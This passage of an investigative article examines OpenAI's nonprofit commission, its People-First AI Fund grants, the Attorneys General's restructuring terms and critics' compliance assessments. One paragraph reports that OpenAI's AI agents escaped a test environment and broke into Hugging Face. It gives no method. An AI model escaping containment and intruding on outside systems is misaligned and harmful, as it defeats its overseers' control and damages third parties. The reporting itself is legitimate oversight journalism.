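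Zingale is not known to have replied publicly to Aguilar's charge of a stunt, or to questions about pay. None of the commissioners immediately answered Obsolete's request for comment in April. He came closest to a reply in the April Associated Press story that also quoted Aguilar, where he said of Huerta that anyone who had paid attention for the past 50 years "knows she will be a force in this conversation". That is a fair point, since Huerta had spent her life confronting employers and was unlikely to take orders from one, but her reputation also helped make the commission useful to OpenAI.

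### What OpenAI gained

OpenAI stood to benefit from the commission even if every member spoke freely. The clearest evidence is the letter the lawyers sent to Bonta two months before the report came out. They listed all five members with their credentials, said the commission would "guide the Nonprofit's charitable activities", and pointed to its outreach to the petitioners. The commission had no findings yet, so OpenAI benefited at that stage from the members' standing and their consultations.

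This supports the critics' suspicion that the commission was useful for public relations. But the commission was a small part of the lawyers' case, which relied mainly on the nonprofit keeping control and on the claim that OpenAI had never diverted charitable assets. Whether the passage about the commission influenced Bonta is unknown.

The lawyers also wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Around the same time, OpenAI was emailing individual members of the coalition to offer a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Aguilar forwarded the letter and an email to Obsolete, complaining that OpenAI was now implying that the coalition worked with Musk. Nothing on record connects the commission to the emails or the drafting of the letter. But it was asking the same groups for ideas that spring, and OpenAI's conduct can't have made them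 more willing to trust the commission.

The commission also helped the critics. OpenAI had vouched for the commission's members to Bonta in May, which made it awkward for the company to dismiss their July requests for a fair valuation and continued oversight by his office.

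## What OpenAI did after the report

OpenAI's board replied on July 17, 2025, a day after the date on the report. In a statement published by OpenAI, the board called what people had told the commission "valuable input" and promised to keep "listening, learning, and building in partnership" with them. It did not adopt any of the recommendations or set a date for considering them.

The day after the report came out, OpenAI announced an initial $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. *A $50 million fund to build with communities* said the company was "answering the call from the Commission." A fund that size is hard to design overnight, so OpenAI had probably planned it before the report came out, perhaps after seeing a draft. OpenAI also linked the fund to a "Nonprofit Jam" it had held that week for 1,000 nonprofit leaders in ten places. The commission may have given OpenAI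 the idea, or OpenAI may have credited the commission for something it already wanted to do.

### The People-First AI Fund

OpenAI named its fund the People-First AI Fund, apparently after the title of the commission's report. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) contains the rules for the first round, which was open from September 8 to October 8. Applicants had to be US public charities with annual budgets under $10 million, and OpenAI would mainly consider those above $500,000. Applicants did not have to be using AI already. The grants were unrestricted, so a nonprofit could spend the money on any part of its work.

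OpenAI wanted applications from groups working on AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. Some of the wording in its rules follows the commission's report so closely that whoever wrote them had very likely read it. The commission had suggested paying "artists, educators, and faith leaders" to explain AI, and OpenAI proposed training "educators, faith leaders, youth mentors, or artists" to make discussions of it more accessible. Both also favored cooperatives and "models of shared value".

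This differed somewhat from the emergency fund the commission had recommended, which was meant to rescue groups that had lost their funders, whether or not their work involved AI. The commission also wanted money to reach local groups through community foundations, but OpenAI excluded organizations that would pass the money on. That exclusion and the budget guideline left the smallest grassroots groups with little chance of getting anything.

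Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), and 208 won grants in December 2025. People, not AI, reviewed the applications in several stages with help from outside experts, according to Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*. Few of the winners specialize in technology. The Associated Press (2025) found that the winners included journalism organizations, dance companies and community groups.

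OpenAI's board directed the other $9.5 million itself. The Foundation named six recipients in 2026, five of them in health. These included Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs, and Dollar For, which helps patients get medical bills forgiven. The sixth recipient, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI. One of the health grants went to a research center inside Boston Children's Hospital. The open call had excluded centers housed in larger institutions, so the board evidently did not apply the same rules to its own grants.

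| Grants | Total | Recipients | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | about $195,000 |
| Board-directed, 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | about $1.6 million |
| Open call, October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | about $307,000 |

The second open call came closer to the commission's advice. According to *Committing to communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation opened it to some community foundations and other regranting organizations but would not give them unrestricted operating money. The call's new subjects were community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. The commission had favored the arts and local media.

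The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the grantees, which are in 35 states and Washington, D.C. One is JustFix, a New York group exploring AI tools to help renters deal with eviction. The commission's report included a very similar example. The Foundation let grantees use any company's AI, or none, which partly addresses Goldman's suspicion in April 2025 that nonprofits would end up buying OpenAI's tools.

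### A fortune that is mostly not cash

The grants are small compared with what the Foundation owns. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion when OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The first open call was roughly 0.03% of that. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, calling it "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits".

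The Foundation has since become the largest US charity by assets. It holds $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, a total of $167 billion, according to a New York Times story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The story draws on the Foundation's latest tax filing, which covers the period to December 31, 2025. The figure was almost a year old when the Times reported it, and the current value is probably higher.

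Very little of this is money the Foundation can spend. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million, so it must have received more cash, presumably from the company. To spend its wealth, it has to sell shares in OpenAI, which is not yet publicly traded, or borrow against them. A stock market listing would make selling much easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy.

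Selling ordinary shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock. But it would leave the Foundation with fewer votes if other shareholders tried to remove a director.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs. According to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. By comparison, OpenAI reported $7.6 million in grants in its 2024 tax filing.

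It is also only about 0.6% of $167 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group opposing the restructuring, pointed out in September that a private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so that rule doesn't apply. A new charity with few staff and hard-to-sell assets also has good reasons to start slowly. The critics have a better argument about timing. Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. On that timeline, much of the Foundation's money would arrive after the event it was supposed to prepare for.

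The causes the commission favored get a small part of the total. Taylor committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health and to what he called AI resilience, technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. He wrote that this built on the commission's recommendations. The commission had mentioned health, science and safety research but gave far more space to organizers, unions, artists and local institutions. The People-First AI Fund's two rounds together equal 0.4% of $25 billion.

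### What the Attorneys General secured

In October 2025 the Attorneys General of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, agreed on conditions not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out Bonta's terms, and Jennings obtained nearly identical ones.

The memorandum confirmed that only the Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, but the Foundation shares the power to remove them with the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explained that those shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They could use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

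When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This partly addresses critics' May 2025 objection that directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the mission against profit. Directors still have to balance the two on other subjects, such as lobbying.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's actions on safety, and it can stop a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The commission had not asked for this power. According to the memorandum, the committee already had it, and the agreement preserved it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board.

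Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. He told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by the two offices for OpenAI's decision to abandon its original plan. Taylor also wrote that talks with the two offices had led to several changes.

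Not For Private Gain thought the result was much better than OpenAI's first proposal but still bad for the mission. It could not tell whether the Foundation had received a fair price. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' cap in return for about 26% of the shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covered or the details of the current caps. Bonta's office relied on a representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needed caution.

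The other problem was that, except for Kolter, the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the corporation, so the directors who were supposed to supervise the corporation were supervising themselves. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI had been asking since April 2025 whether the nonprofit was truly independent, and the restructuring did little to resolve that question. The news site CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the Foundation's independence and got no response, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

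### A year under the agreement

In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain checked whether OpenAI had kept 20 commitments from the agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight for lack of contrary evidence. It thought OpenAI was potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It was unsure about the rest or thought OpenAI had complied only in part.

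The best evidence that the Foundation's control works came from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders don't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted more time, so they can't tell how much these cases tested the Foundation's control.

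That July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether Kolter's committee had known about earlier warning signs. It found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff.

Taylor's testimony in the same lawsuit was less reassuring than Kolter's. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is close to the typical corporate foundation that Rose Chan Loui of UCLA had feared in April 2025. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and the nonprofit was never meant to do the company's research.

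The memorandum required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Not For Private Gain had written its update before the appointment, and Christiano fits its request for a director with expertise in safety oversight. But he and Kolter are only two of the Foundation's 11 directors.

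That ratio is one of the main complaints in *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and suspected that it had appointed Christiano to quiet the uproar over Hugging Face. They noted that Bonta's office had announced an investigation of the attack. In May, they had told Bonta that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". *OpenAI Report Card* also lists business deals that could divide directors' loyalties, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum.

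Christiano has a vote and no seat on the corporation's board, whatever OpenAI's motive for appointing him. The critics have a stronger case about the other nine. The arrangement could fail even if all nine are honest, because they must oversee decisions they have just made in another role.

### The commission's five tests

The commission proposed a report card with five possible tests of OpenAI and its competitors. The separate *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI against the law and the memorandum, so its grades do not show whether OpenAI listened to the commission.

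The table compares the public record up to early December 2026 with the commission's tests and some of its main recommendations. "Not met" means that OpenAI has announced no such step. The last column separates results that OpenAI credits to the commission from those that only match its advice.

| What the commission wanted | Result | Main evidence | Does OpenAI credit the commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
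| Test 1: a new mission and values charter | Not met | OpenAI kept its existing Charter | No |
| Test 2: capital for civic groups | Partly met | $100 million in grants, mostly to community nonprofits | Yes |
| Test 3: community governance with real consequences | Not met | Outside experts review applications, but no community body has a known power to decide | No |
| Test 4: grantmaking that shares influence, supports new ideas and respects human leadership | Partly met | Open calls and unrestricted grants, but no announced term limits or human-leadership rule | For the fund only |
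| Test 5: similar integrity from other AI companies | Unknown | No systematic comparison | No |
| Fair valuation | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed the warrant's full terms | No |
| Independent board | Partly met | Two of 11 directors serve only the nonprofit | No |
| Guaranteed funding from the company | Partly met | A large stake and free services, but no guaranteed income | No |
| Continued Attorney General oversight | Met | Regular meetings and advance notice of major changes | No |
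| Emergency fund | Partly met | Quick, flexible grants, but with a focus on AI | Yes |
| Regular public reporting | Partly met | Grant lists and selection criteria, but no annual mission report by September 2026 | No |
| Independent safety research | Partly met | A promised program, with little public detail on who gets the money | Loosely |
| An explicit rule that a human leads the nonprofit | Not met | No announced rule | No |

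Some of these marks are debatable. On the charter, OpenAI could point out that the memorandum requires the corporation to publish the existing Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. That protects some important promises, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. But the commission knew about that Charter and still recommended a new one with a wider scope.

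The Foundation only partly controlled public reporting. The commission wanted annual reports from the nonprofit, but the memorandum requires them from the corporation, with the first due around the end of October 2026. The commission also wanted the nonprofit to acknowledge mistakes and show how public input had changed its decisions. The Foundation wrote that feedback had shaped its 2026 rules, and one visible change is that they admit regranting organizations. It did not say which suggestions it had rejected.

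Claw Times (2026) listed independent testing and foundational safety research among the Foundation's plans. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, runs the program. He knows the technology well, but he may have to fund outsiders whose findings could cost his old company money. Not For Private Gain had warned of this conflict in November 2025, before his appointment. Publishing a list of grants with the researchers' terms of independence would do much to resolve this concern.

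The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive as of September 2026. People run its programs, and nobody has suggested that it plans to put an AI in charge, but the commission wanted an explicit commitment to human leadership.

The fifth test covers the whole industry, and the commission singled out how companies respond to job losses. There is a little evidence on this from June 2026, when the Foundation joined Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft as a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the other companies seemed to be paying from their business budgets. If OpenAI used charitable money for something its business would otherwise have funded, its contribution added less than theirs did.

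OpenAI credits the commission most clearly for the People-First AI Fund. The Foundation wrote in 2026 that it had launched the fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission". Taylor said only that the $25 billion built on the commission's advice. The changes to control and oversight also match some of that advice, but OpenAI and the Attorneys General attribute them to their negotiations with each other.
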